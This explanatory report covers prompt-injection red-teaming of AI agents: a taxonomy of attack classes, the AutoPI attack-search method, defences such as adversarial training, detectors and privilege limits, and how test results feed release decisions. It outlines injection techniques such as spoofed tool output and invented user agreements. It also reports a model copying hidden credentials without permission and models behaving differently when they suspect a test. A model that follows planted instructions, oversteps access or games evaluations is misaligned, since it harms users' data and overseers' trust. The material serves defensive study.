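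The list is based on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction, in which the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, considers the situation and chooses a form of response. An attacker can interfere with each of these six steps by changing one part of the text without changing the request. The list therefore has six classes of attack, divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

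| Class | What it changes | How an email might ask for the tax documents | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | It makes forwarding them a step in the user's own task | 7 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | It imitates the format of a tool's output | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter | It puts the instruction in code or a foreign language | 8 |
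| Social engineering | The reason to comply | It claims that an accountant needs them today | 7 |
| Scenario framing | The situation | It describes the mailbox as part of a simulation | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | It forbids the assistant to ask for confirmation | 3 |

A single attack email can use several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis collected more than 440,000 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them. Among the labelled attacks that came from benchmarks, the median attack combined three techniques from two classes. The first author independently labelled 300 attacks, and the model's choice of techniques matched his or hers with a score of 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement.

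The labels showed that the agent benchmarks researchers normally use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six classes. People who attacked an email assistant with working defences in a public contest relied on structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering much more than the benchmark attacks do.

### How AutoPI searches the catalogue

AutoPI turns this catalogue into a search plan. Its fullest version attacks each scenario in three phases and stops at the first success:

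1. It tries the benchmark's stock injection.
2. It sweeps the catalogue. For each of 132 sub-techniques (the published 131 plus one extra entry), a language model reads the definition, the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes one short line that uses that sub-technique.
3. It refines the failures. A judge reads the transcript and says what went wrong, for instance that the agent treated the line as data or noticed that it was out of place. The first model then writes up to three new variants of the line without leaving the sub-technique.

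This makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the attacker wants the agent to send her a phishing link. The seventh attempt succeeded with a one-line fake error message on the article's page that offered the link as a fallback.

Damianakis and Psounis sweep first because they suppose that successful injections form clusters, roughly one per technique, and that small edits rarely lead from one cluster to another. If so, an attacker that only rewrites its last attempt will stay near its starting point. They treat this idea as an unproven intuition. They also ran a version that skips the sweep, aims for a high success rate, and rewrites the stock injection up to 600 times.

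They compared both versions with three rivals against Qwen3.6-35B:

| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Attempts per scenario at equal cost | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock injection | No | 1 (not matched) | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | No | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the stock injection | No | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
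| *Climbing the Hill* | Yes | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoDojo | No | 99 per entry point, plus 5 replays (about three times the cost) | 62.2%, without the office world | 21 |

The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's sweep but with ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The techniques column comes from a longer test in which the trained rivals had 100 attempts per scenario, so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain their narrower range. Even together, the three rivals succeeded with only 28 techniques.

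The two versions of AutoPI are the best evidence for the clusters, because they use the same models and most of the same code. After 529 attempts, the version without the sweep had broken 67.0% of scenarios, compared with 42.9% for the version with it. But 99% of the successes without the sweep kept at least one technique from the stock injection, and that version found no new technique after the hundredth attempt. The version with the sweep had found 24 techniques by then and went on to find seven more.

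The stock injection was written for AgentDojo, so the rewriting version, which has no sweep, had a strong start there. On 41 of Gray Swan's contest scenarios, where the same injection never worked, the sweep broke 14 and the rewriting version broke 12 with the same number of attempts. This fits the idea that local rewriting depends on a good starting point, but a difference of two scenarios is too small to confirm it.

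A tester could use both versions of AutoPI, one to measure how often the agent fails and the other to find how many ways it fails. Together they broke 70.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios. The variety matters most to developers who want to train on the results, although Damianakis and Psounis did not test whether training a model on AutoPI's attacks helps.

### Whose list of techniques

AutoPI was almost certain to score well, because Damianakis and Psounis wrote the catalogue, built AutoPI to work through it and then scored every attacker by how much of the catalogue it covered. With a different catalogue, the gap between 31 and 22 might shrink or reverse.

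Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every successful injection with the techniques it used, without being told which attacker had written it. A label counted if at least two of the three runs agreed. This prevented AutoPI from getting credit merely for attempting a technique. In 22% of the scenarios that the sweep broke, the labels did not include the technique AutoPI had set out to use.

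An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so a fairer comparison uses random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's sweep still came first, with an average of 22.9 techniques, followed by PIMiner with 20.4 and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* with 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner is much smaller in these samples than across all successes, where the counts were 31 and 22. The lead widens to 26.0 against 20.8 if the samples include only scenarios that the stock injection can't break.

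Variety can also be measured without the catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis removed the attacker's goal from each injection, used a text-encoding model to convert the remaining text into a list of numbers, and measured the distances between these lists. Across all scenarios, the injections from AutoPI's sweep and PIMiner were about equally varied with one encoder, and PIMiner's were more varied with the other. In scenarios where the stock injection failed, AutoPI's were more varied with both encoders. These results support the claim that AutoPI's attacks are varied, but not that they are always the most varied.

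The checks leave some problems unsolved:

- The contest scenarios gave the opposite ranking. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's sweep 8.8. PIMiner packs about five techniques into each injection and AutoPI fewer than two, so small samples favour PIMiner.
- The labelling model's safety filter blocked some calls. As a result, 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios on AgentDojo and 5% of those from *Climbing the Hill* dropped out of the count, which could hide techniques that only they used.
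- Nobody has yet run AutoPI with a different catalogue.

Damianakis and Psounis accept that the six classes in PIAtlas are a heuristic choice and that two of them could reasonably be merged. They compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. They would add one only if attacks worked through a part of the text that no class covers, could not fit into an existing class as a technique, appeared in at least three independent sources and called for a different kind of defence. Setting these rules in advance makes it harder to adjust the classes to suit a result, although Damianakis and Psounis currently apply the rules themselves.

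Even with a complete list of techniques, coverage records only whether each one worked at least once, whereas the argument for coverage concerns the survival rate against the best attack of each kind. A technique that broke one scenario in 900 counts as much as one that broke half of them. A technique with no success may be one that the agent resists, one that AutoPI tried with only a few clumsy lines, or one that came late in the sweep, after another had already worked. To measure survival rates, testers would have to attack every scenario with one technique at a time, as Google did with turn injection. That takes far more attempts, so they might do it only for the few techniques that look most dangerous.

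Whether a discovery counts as new can also depend on the list used to classify it. ASPIRE hid an attack in the title of an empty Slack channel, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace. ASPIRE counts the channel title as a new place of entry and therefore as part of a new weakness. PIAtlas may count nothing new, because the wording could belong to a technique already on its list. Developers need ASPIRE's count to decide which fields an agent may read, and PIAtlas's count to choose attacks for training.

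## Turning successful attacks into stronger defences

Suppose a framework attacks the inbox assistant, and one of its emails gets the assistant to send the tax documents to an outside address. In the email, the attacker model quotes an exchange it made up, in which the user seems to have promised the documents to an accountant. The log shows the engineers that the assistant can fail, but not why or how widely.

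### From log entry to diagnosis

They begin by sending the same email another 20 times, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. If the attack works 14 times, they have a failure they can reproduce and a success rate to compare with the rate after the repair.

The trajectory shows where things went wrong. The assistant had to open the email to summarise it, so that step was fine. It then reasoned that the user had already agreed to send the documents, searched for them and called the mail tool. The attack could have been stopped at three points, each needing a different fix: the model could have recognised that the agreement appeared only in a stranger's email, a filter could have flagged the email before the model read it, or the harness could have refused to send a tax file to an address the user had never written to.

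The engineers also need to know how much the repair has to cover, so they change one part of the attack at a time. If the email fails without the invented exchange, the exchange is probably what makes the attack work. If the same text works in a calendar invitation, a repair that checks only emails will miss that version. They keep these variants as tests.

Google does much of this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Gavish (2026) reports in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check whether it duplicates a known one, record its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar routine, in which the company reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks that people report after release.

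### What each repair guarantees

| Repair | In the inbox case | What it guarantees | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The model learns to finish the summary and disregard the invented promise | Nothing about any single email, though failures become rarer | Needless refusals, weaker performance on other tasks |
| Adding a detector | A classifier reads each email first and flags hostile text | Nothing about an email that looks harmless to the classifier | False alarms |
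| Limiting the system | The harness blocks attachments to unknown addresses | The blocked action can't happen, whatever the email says, if the rule and the software are correct | The action is also unavailable when the user wants it |

Only the limit on attachments provides a guarantee, and it is narrow. Blocking attachments doesn't stop a hostile email from putting a false payment date in the summary, or prevent data from leaving through another tool, such as one that shares a folder. Training gives only partial protection, but it covers all of these attacks.

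Some repairs are also faster than others. Gavish explains that Google can change some protections through simple configuration updates, which are faster than retraining a model. These protections include requests for user confirmation, the removal of suspicious links and rules on the order in which an agent may use tools. In urgent cases, engineers can block a specific text pattern. This stops only emails that contain the pattern, but it may hold off copies of an attack while engineers work on a longer-lasting repair.

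### Training Gemini 2.5 on attacks

Developers can train a model to resist injections with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate a correct response they supply for each attack, or with reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 on a large set of realistic scenarios in which an automated red team had generated effective injections aimed at sensitive information. Gemini learned to ignore the planted instruction and answer the user's original request. Google DeepMind says this significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks.

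The size of the improvement depends on the attack. Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the stored prompts that had worked against Gemini 2.0, but the strongest new attacks still succeeded more than half the time. In the inbox case, the overnight email would probably stop working after this kind of training, but the framework might well find another that works by the following night.

Earlier research often found that adversarial training, in which models are trained on attacks, made them worse at their normal work. Shi and colleagues argue that developers can avoid this with enough effort, but they also call such training "clearly not sufficient as a defense in isolation", because nobody can list every possible attack. The work also has to continue as models improve. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so a more capable successor could lose some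 of the protection that training had added.

### Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead, adding attacks from GPT-Red to the training of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI's two accounts differ).

A model may simply recognise an attack it has trained on, so OpenAI separated the training attacks from the test attacks. It ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back from training one whole dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and everything involving coding agents.

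On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the set. In the repeat of Gray Swan's contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. These results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had selected many of the held-out attacks for their strength, while the contest figure averages over every attempt, including the poor ones. OpenAI also says that ambiguous cases and scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. When it replayed the human contestants' attacks, none worked after a person corrected one wrong verdict.

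The largest reported gain was on direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But the two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red's attacks. A smaller controlled experiment is better evidence. OpenAI trained copies of a defender against three kinds of attacker: a model that only followed a prompt, the same model with the ability to test its attacks first, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out direct injections.

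A model can also resist attacks by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI checked for this with general capability tests and tasks designed to catch excessive refusal, and reports that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". It gives no figures for the refusal tests, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase in refusals the tests could have missed. The claim is more believable because the models defending against GPT-Red in training earned full reward only if they also finished the user's task.

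An agent that resists attackers may also still overstep its user's limits. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, with no attacker involved, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so the model searched for hidden credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. Limiting which credentials the agent can reach would have helped here as well as against an injection, which is one advantage over training aimed at hostile text.

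### When narrow attack data backfires

Not every successful attack is worth adding to the training data. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis summarise. Adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The clustered attacks came from a capable method, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Still, a rise of five points in one experiment is stronger evidence that narrow data fails to help than that it regularly does harm.

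A model trained on successful attacks may learn the wrong rule. If every attack in the training data claims to come from an administrator, the model can earn its reward by rejecting messages that make this claim, and training gives it no incentive to learn the general rule that it should not follow instructions in any email.

Damianakis and Psounis describe a similar problem at Anthropic, this time involving the source of an attack. They say the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that training to recognise injections in tool results made early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes, such as a paragraph copied from a web page without noticing what it contains. Perhaps the model had learned that tool results are suspect and user messages are safe, a rule that fails when a user message includes untrusted text. A team that tested only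 tool results would have seen its scores improve while this weakness grew.

There is some evidence that training on more varied attacks strengthens defences. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks in which models resisted unseen attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more attack skills. SecAlign may be an exception, since this training method used only two simple kinds of attack and seemed to protect against stronger, unseen ones. However, adaptive attackers later broke its successor, MetaSecAlign.

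RETA, a defence built by He and colleagues, addresses this problem in two stages. In the first, an attacker model is rewarded for successful attacks and for strategies not covered by its earlier ones. In the second, the defender trains on the collected attacks. It is rewarded for rejecting the attack, finishing the user's task and reasoning about whether its next action follows from what the user asked. Against the two models tested, six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded on average 2.92% and 3.75% of the time, and none exceeded 10%. These are good results, but they come from small open models.

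For the inbox assistant, the engineers should therefore train on more than the accountant email and its rewordings. They could add attacks that use other techniques and places of entry, along with harmless emails that mention accountants, so that the assistant doesn't learn to treat the word as a sign of an attack. They should also keep at least one technique and one place of entry out of training, so they can check whether the repair has made the assistant more vulnerable to attacks of those kinds.

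### Detectors and the question they ask

A company can use a detector to protect an assistant whose model it can't retrain. Anthropic uses detection alongside training, with classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the model's context for commands in hidden text, altered images or deceptive buttons. Anthropic still says that no browser agent is immune to these attacks.

He and colleagues argue that detectors have a basic weakness because they check whether text looks like an injection. The attacker writes that text and can change everything the detector looks at while keeping the same goal. In one of their examples, a filter that had learned to spot commands missed a version that presented the harmful step as a decision already made in a meeting. The user's request is a better reference point because an outsider can't change it, so RETA's reasoning step compares each action with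 that request.

Their measurements support the argument less clearly than they appear to. Across several published defences on one small model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so some of the increase must come from that choice.

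Checking the assistant's actions against the user's request helps less when the request is open-ended. If the user asks the assistant to deal with everything in the inbox, the accountant email might pass the check.

Detectors also hinder honest users. OpenAI's system card describes this problem with a different kind of protection, the safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. They block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and OpenAI accepts that they inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. An equally strict email filter would need a similar fallback, such as a folder where the user can see what the assistant has skipped.

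### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

System-level defences are built on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. CaMeL and Progent are two ways to prevent harm when that happens.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program. For the morning summary, the program would fetch the unread messages, have each one summarised and display the result. The second model reads the messages and writes the summaries, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can enforce rules such as never sending private files to an address found in a stranger's email.

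The accountant email reaches only the second model, so it may corrupt the summary but can't add a step that searches for tax files. This separation also makes the assistant less flexible. If the user asks it to do whatever Anna's latest email requests, the first model can't plan the work without knowing what the email says. This helps to explain why the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL in *AutoDojo*.

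Progent keeps the agent's usual loop and checks each tool call against a set of privilege rules. Each rule names a tool and the conditions under which the agent may use it. During the morning summary, the assistant might have permission to read mail but not send it. A hijacked model could still write the call that sends the documents, but Progent would reject it.

The protection then depends largely on the rules. An attacker who has taken over a contact's account can still receive the documents if the assistant may email anyone in the user's contacts, but an assistant barred from emailing anyone can't answer mail. A language model can draft rules for each request, but its mistakes leave gaps in the protection or prevent the assistant from finishing tasks.

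Of two related defences, DRIFT changes its rules as the task proceeds and tries to isolate injected text, while ROPE bases its rules on where data came from. When Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's successful injections, 7.7% worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. With these defences, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points.

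These success rates are a lower bound on what the same attacker could achieve, because AutoPI wrote the injections for an agent without the defences. An attacker that could see the failures might name an approved recipient or choose a tool that the rules had overlooked. It could try the stored injection first and rewrite it only if it failed, so adapting could add successes without losing any. The adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo* also had little success against these defences, which suggests that the true rates may not be much higher, although a more persistent attacker might do better.

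The loss of usefulness is harder to dismiss, because an assistant that fails an extra fifth or third of its tasks may lose its users to one with no such limits. Damianakis and Psounis also point out that a well-trained model can do well without added defences, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did against all their attackers. That result isn't directly comparable with the replay, because the models and the attackers' opportunities differed, but it suggests limiting only the actions that would do serious harm and relying on the model for the rest. The inbox assistant could, for instance, summarise and draft freely but ask the user before sending a file to a new address.

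### Google Workspace's cycle

Google has organised these repairs into a routine, which Gavish described in April 2026. It collects new attacks from its human testers, its automated red team, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. After cataloguing an attack, the team generates variants of it with a tool called Simula, using some for training and the rest for validation. Google then retrains its classifiers, revises the instructions for the language models that act as filters, and trains Gemini itself on fresh attack patterns.

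To measure how well a new defence works, Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, once with the defence on and once with it off. Everything else stays the same, so any difference should come from the defence. Comparing successive models does not isolate the defence's effect in this way.

Gavish gives no success rates, however. The only figure, a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, measures test production and not how many attacks the defences stop. The split between training and validation may also make the results look better than they should. If variants of the accountant email end up in both sets, a classifier can pass validation because it was trained on very similar emails. Holding back every variant of some attacks from training would be a harder and more useful check.

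### Repeating the test on later versions

A fix can stop working when developers train the next model or rewrite the system prompt, so the engineers should rerun the accountant email and its variants each time. OpenAI publishes results from two tests of known injections. The first uses attacks in the output of connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and the second uses stronger attacks on search and function calling. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted.

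| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The connector test can now detect only declines in performance, because scores are already close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports that the new version of Sol scored 100% on this test but gives no score for the harder one. The result usefully shows that an old repair has held, but not that the update resists new attacks any better.

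Even the harder test is a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker. Luna's score is within about five points of Terra's, yet on another benchmark the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke Luna far more often than Terra. A developer who used the table to choose between the two models would miss that difference.

After each update, the engineers also need to run a new adaptive attack and test the assistant on ordinary requests to check that it hasn't become less useful.

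### Whether attackers and defenders can keep improving each other

OpenAI hopes that training against a more robust model will make the next GPT-Red stronger, and that the stronger GPT-Red will then help make the next model more robust. OpenAI calls this a "flywheel" for safety.

The results so far fit that hope. GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each OpenAI release, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Other developers have made progress too. The Decoder reported that in a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

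But the process could stall if GPT-Red stops improving. An attacker learns little when nearly all its attempts fail, as GPT-Red's direct injections against Sol now do. OpenAI can ease this by adding weaker defenders or new kinds of task, and GPT-Red can test its attacks before submitting them. If GPT-Red did stop learning, its success rate would stay low, and OpenAI could mistake that for evidence that the model is robust. Attackers from outside the company are the best way to tell whether the model is robust or GPT-Red has stopped learning.

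Many people who build these defences expect to contain injection but not eliminate it. Shi and colleagues cite a consensus among researchers, dating back to work on image classifiers, that training alone can't fully solve the underlying weakness. Gavish writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved.

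The two views are compatible, because a failure rate can keep falling without reaching zero, but they imply different limits around the model. Someone who expects training to solve the problem might remove the confirmation step once the assistant's scores are good enough. That seems premature on present evidence. Even at a failure rate of 0.05%, an attacker who wrote to enough assistants would collect some tax documents. Requiring the assistant to ask before sending them would still stop most of those thefts, if users read the question before agreeing.

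## How red-team results enter the decision to release

Suppose that after the repairs, the inbox assistant forwards the tax documents in 1% of attempts. The company has to decide whether to release it, and the 1% doesn't settle the matter. To get from "our attackers rarely succeeded" to "we may release this agent", the company also has to accept four premises:

1. The attackers were strong enough. Hostile strangers won't do much better than the framework did.
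2. The tested system is the one that users will get, and it behaves the same way outside a test.
3. The remaining failures are tolerable, given how much harm each one does and how often people will use the assistant.
4. The company will catch new attacks before they do much damage.

### Whether the test matches the release

Google makes the attacks in its own framework as strong as it can, because weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Even extensive testing can miss vulnerabilities. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying more than 30 known jailbreak techniques, and none found a universal way past its safeguards. The security company Arms Cyber reported that people broke the safeguards within 48 hours of the launch. Both accounts can be true, because a jailbreak can get some forbidden answers without being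 universal. Arms Cyber, as a security company, also has an interest in reporting broken safeguards. But the public could also invent techniques that weren't on the testers' list.

The system tested can also differ from the one released, because developers save several versions of a model during training. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results for the final versions unless it specifies otherwise, but some of its biology scores come from an earlier version without harmlessness training, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but results from such a version couldn't justify releasing an inbox assistant, because its refusals are part of what the company wants to test.

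Safeguards outside the model can greatly lower the success rate of injection attacks. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% once Anthropic added its safeguards. A company that builds on the model needs to know which figure applies to its product.

A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits, in which 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

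Those audits cover behaviour in general, not resistance to injection, and a suspicious model might be just as suspicious of a real email. But if the inbox assistant rejects the accountant email partly because the mailbox looks fake, it will fail more than 1% of the time in a real mailbox. The engineers could test for this by running the same attacks in a sparse mailbox and in one full of believable correspondence.

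### One success rate, two decisions

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques, and called it "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". How meaningful depends on what the agent can do. A rough estimate is

expected loss = requests × share that meet an attack × success rate × average loss per success

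Suppose users send an assistant 10 million requests a month, and one request in 10,000 leads it to a hostile email. It then faces 1,000 attacks a month, and at a 1% success rate, ten succeed. The table compares an assistant that can only read and summarise mail with one that can also pay bills. The amounts are invented.

| | Read-only assistant | Assistant that can make payments |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a successful attack | A false statement in a summary | Money goes to the attacker |
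| Successes per month | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss per success | $20 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $200 | $20,000 |

Most companies would release the read-only assistant, provided it cannot send data out, even by loading an image from an address the attacker chose. Releasing the payment assistant is harder to justify, even for a company that could easily refund $20,000, because an agent that can pay people gives criminals a reason to write to it. If the share of requests that meet an attack rises tenfold, the expected loss reaches $200,000 a month. In the worst case, which the average does not show, one of the victims is a firm that was about to pay a six-figure invoice.

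To cut the payment assistant's expected loss to $200 by making the model more robust, the company would need to lower the attack success rate to 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. Limiting what the agent can do is much easier. If the company caps each payment at $50 and users decline nine out of ten hijacked payments when the assistant asks for confirmation, the expected loss is at most $50 a month, even if the model is unchanged and the attack success rate stays at 1%.

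Red-teaming supplies only one number in this estimate, the success rate. The company has to guess the other three before release, and the success rate can change suddenly. Suppose someone discovers an email that works half the time and every attacker switches to it. At 1,000 attacks a month, about 17 would succeed each day. If the company took a week to notice, attackers would have succeeded nearly 120 times, almost as many as in a year at the tested rate. The speed of the company's response could therefore matter more than whether the tested rate was 1% or 2%.

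Developers plan for attacks that their tests missed. Google DeepMind accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google's Workspace team keeps searching for new attacks. Users may not notice an attack that is already under way, because a hijacked assistant may still finish its summary as usual. To detect the attack, the company would have to look for patterns across its logs, such as dozens of assistants sending files to the same unfamiliar address.

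### What developers publish about injection

Early in 2026, customers had little published data for comparing models' resistance to attack. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks but did not break down attack success rates by use or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than earlier models without publishing absolute rates. Anthropic had begun to publish attack success rates for four kinds of use.

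More figures have appeared since then. By Damianakis and Psounis's account, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes survival rates after 150 attempts. These are some of the published results:

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, general adaptive attacker | 150 per scenario | Attacker broke 40% of scenarios |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, turn injection only | 150 per scenario | Attacker broke 64% of scenarios |
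| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Contest scenarios, GPT-Red | Rate per submitted attack | Under 4% |

Google's figures are by far the highest, but its attacker had ten times as many attempts as the one in Gray Swan's general test, and the scenarios and attackers also differed. A customer who chose the model with the lowest figure would be rewarding the developer with the easiest test.

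A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios are representative, the true share in which an attack could succeed may be as high as 2.3%. That rate would be excellent for an agent that reads news sites, but too high for one that makes payments without asking.

A summary of test results can hide a weakness. In its September 2026 card for Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but acknowledges one exception, apparently the model's weakness to instructions in text that a user pastes. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. This is true of the tests, but a company whose customers paste web pages into a chat would want to know about the exception before switching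 models.

### No published rate that would stop a release

No developer appears to have named an injection success rate above which it would hold back an agent. The formal thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Google's Argon report likewise assesses critical capability levels in areas including cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

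Even those thresholds leave a lot to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessments "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. When Mythos 5.2 scored higher than earlier models on biology tests without crossing the threshold, he asked what score would have crossed it.

A company can set a limit for injection for each product, even though a single limit for all agents would be too strict for some and too lax for others, as the two assistants above illustrate. It could decide before testing that it will not release the payment assistant if the expected loss exceeds some amount. Without such a decision, managers who have already announced a launch date can find almost any result acceptable.

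A written safety argument can also make the release decision harder to manipulate. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about the danger from misaligned models into eight numbered claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

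The same format would suit the inbox assistant. The company would have to write down its evidence for each of the four premises, and a reviewer could start with the weakest. For many agents, the weakest would probably be the premise about catching new attacks, because red-teaming before release provides hardly any evidence for it.

### Choices between release and refusal

Developers often release a model in a restricted form. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some risky topics. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and according to *Introducing Claude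 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that Google would release the model first to trusted cyber defenders, without its cyber guardrails, and later to developers, businesses and consumers.

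These arrangements are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious users. They do much less to prevent prompt injection, because a company can vet the owner of a mailbox but not the strangers who write to it. Limiting the agent's powers and extending them gradually helps against injection. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, recommends regular red-teaming and progressive deployment, in which an agent gains autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the agency also urged organisations to put controls in the harness.

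The inbox assistant could start by reading mail and drafting replies. Later it could send mail to people the user already writes to, and only after that pay bills, with a spending cap and a confirmation step. Anthropic similarly began with a limited release of its Chrome agent in August 2025, opening it to 1,000 users as a trial when attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time with its new defences.

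A small trial can reveal crude problems, such as a confirmation message that nobody reads, but it is unlikely to reveal rare ones. If 1,000 users each make 100 requests a month and one request in 10,000 encounters an attack, the assistant will face about ten attacks a month. If 1% of attacks succeed, the company should expect one success every ten months. A first month without a successful attack is therefore not a reason to add payments in the second.

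### Legal duties to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists red-teaming among the methods for evaluating a model. Signatories also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

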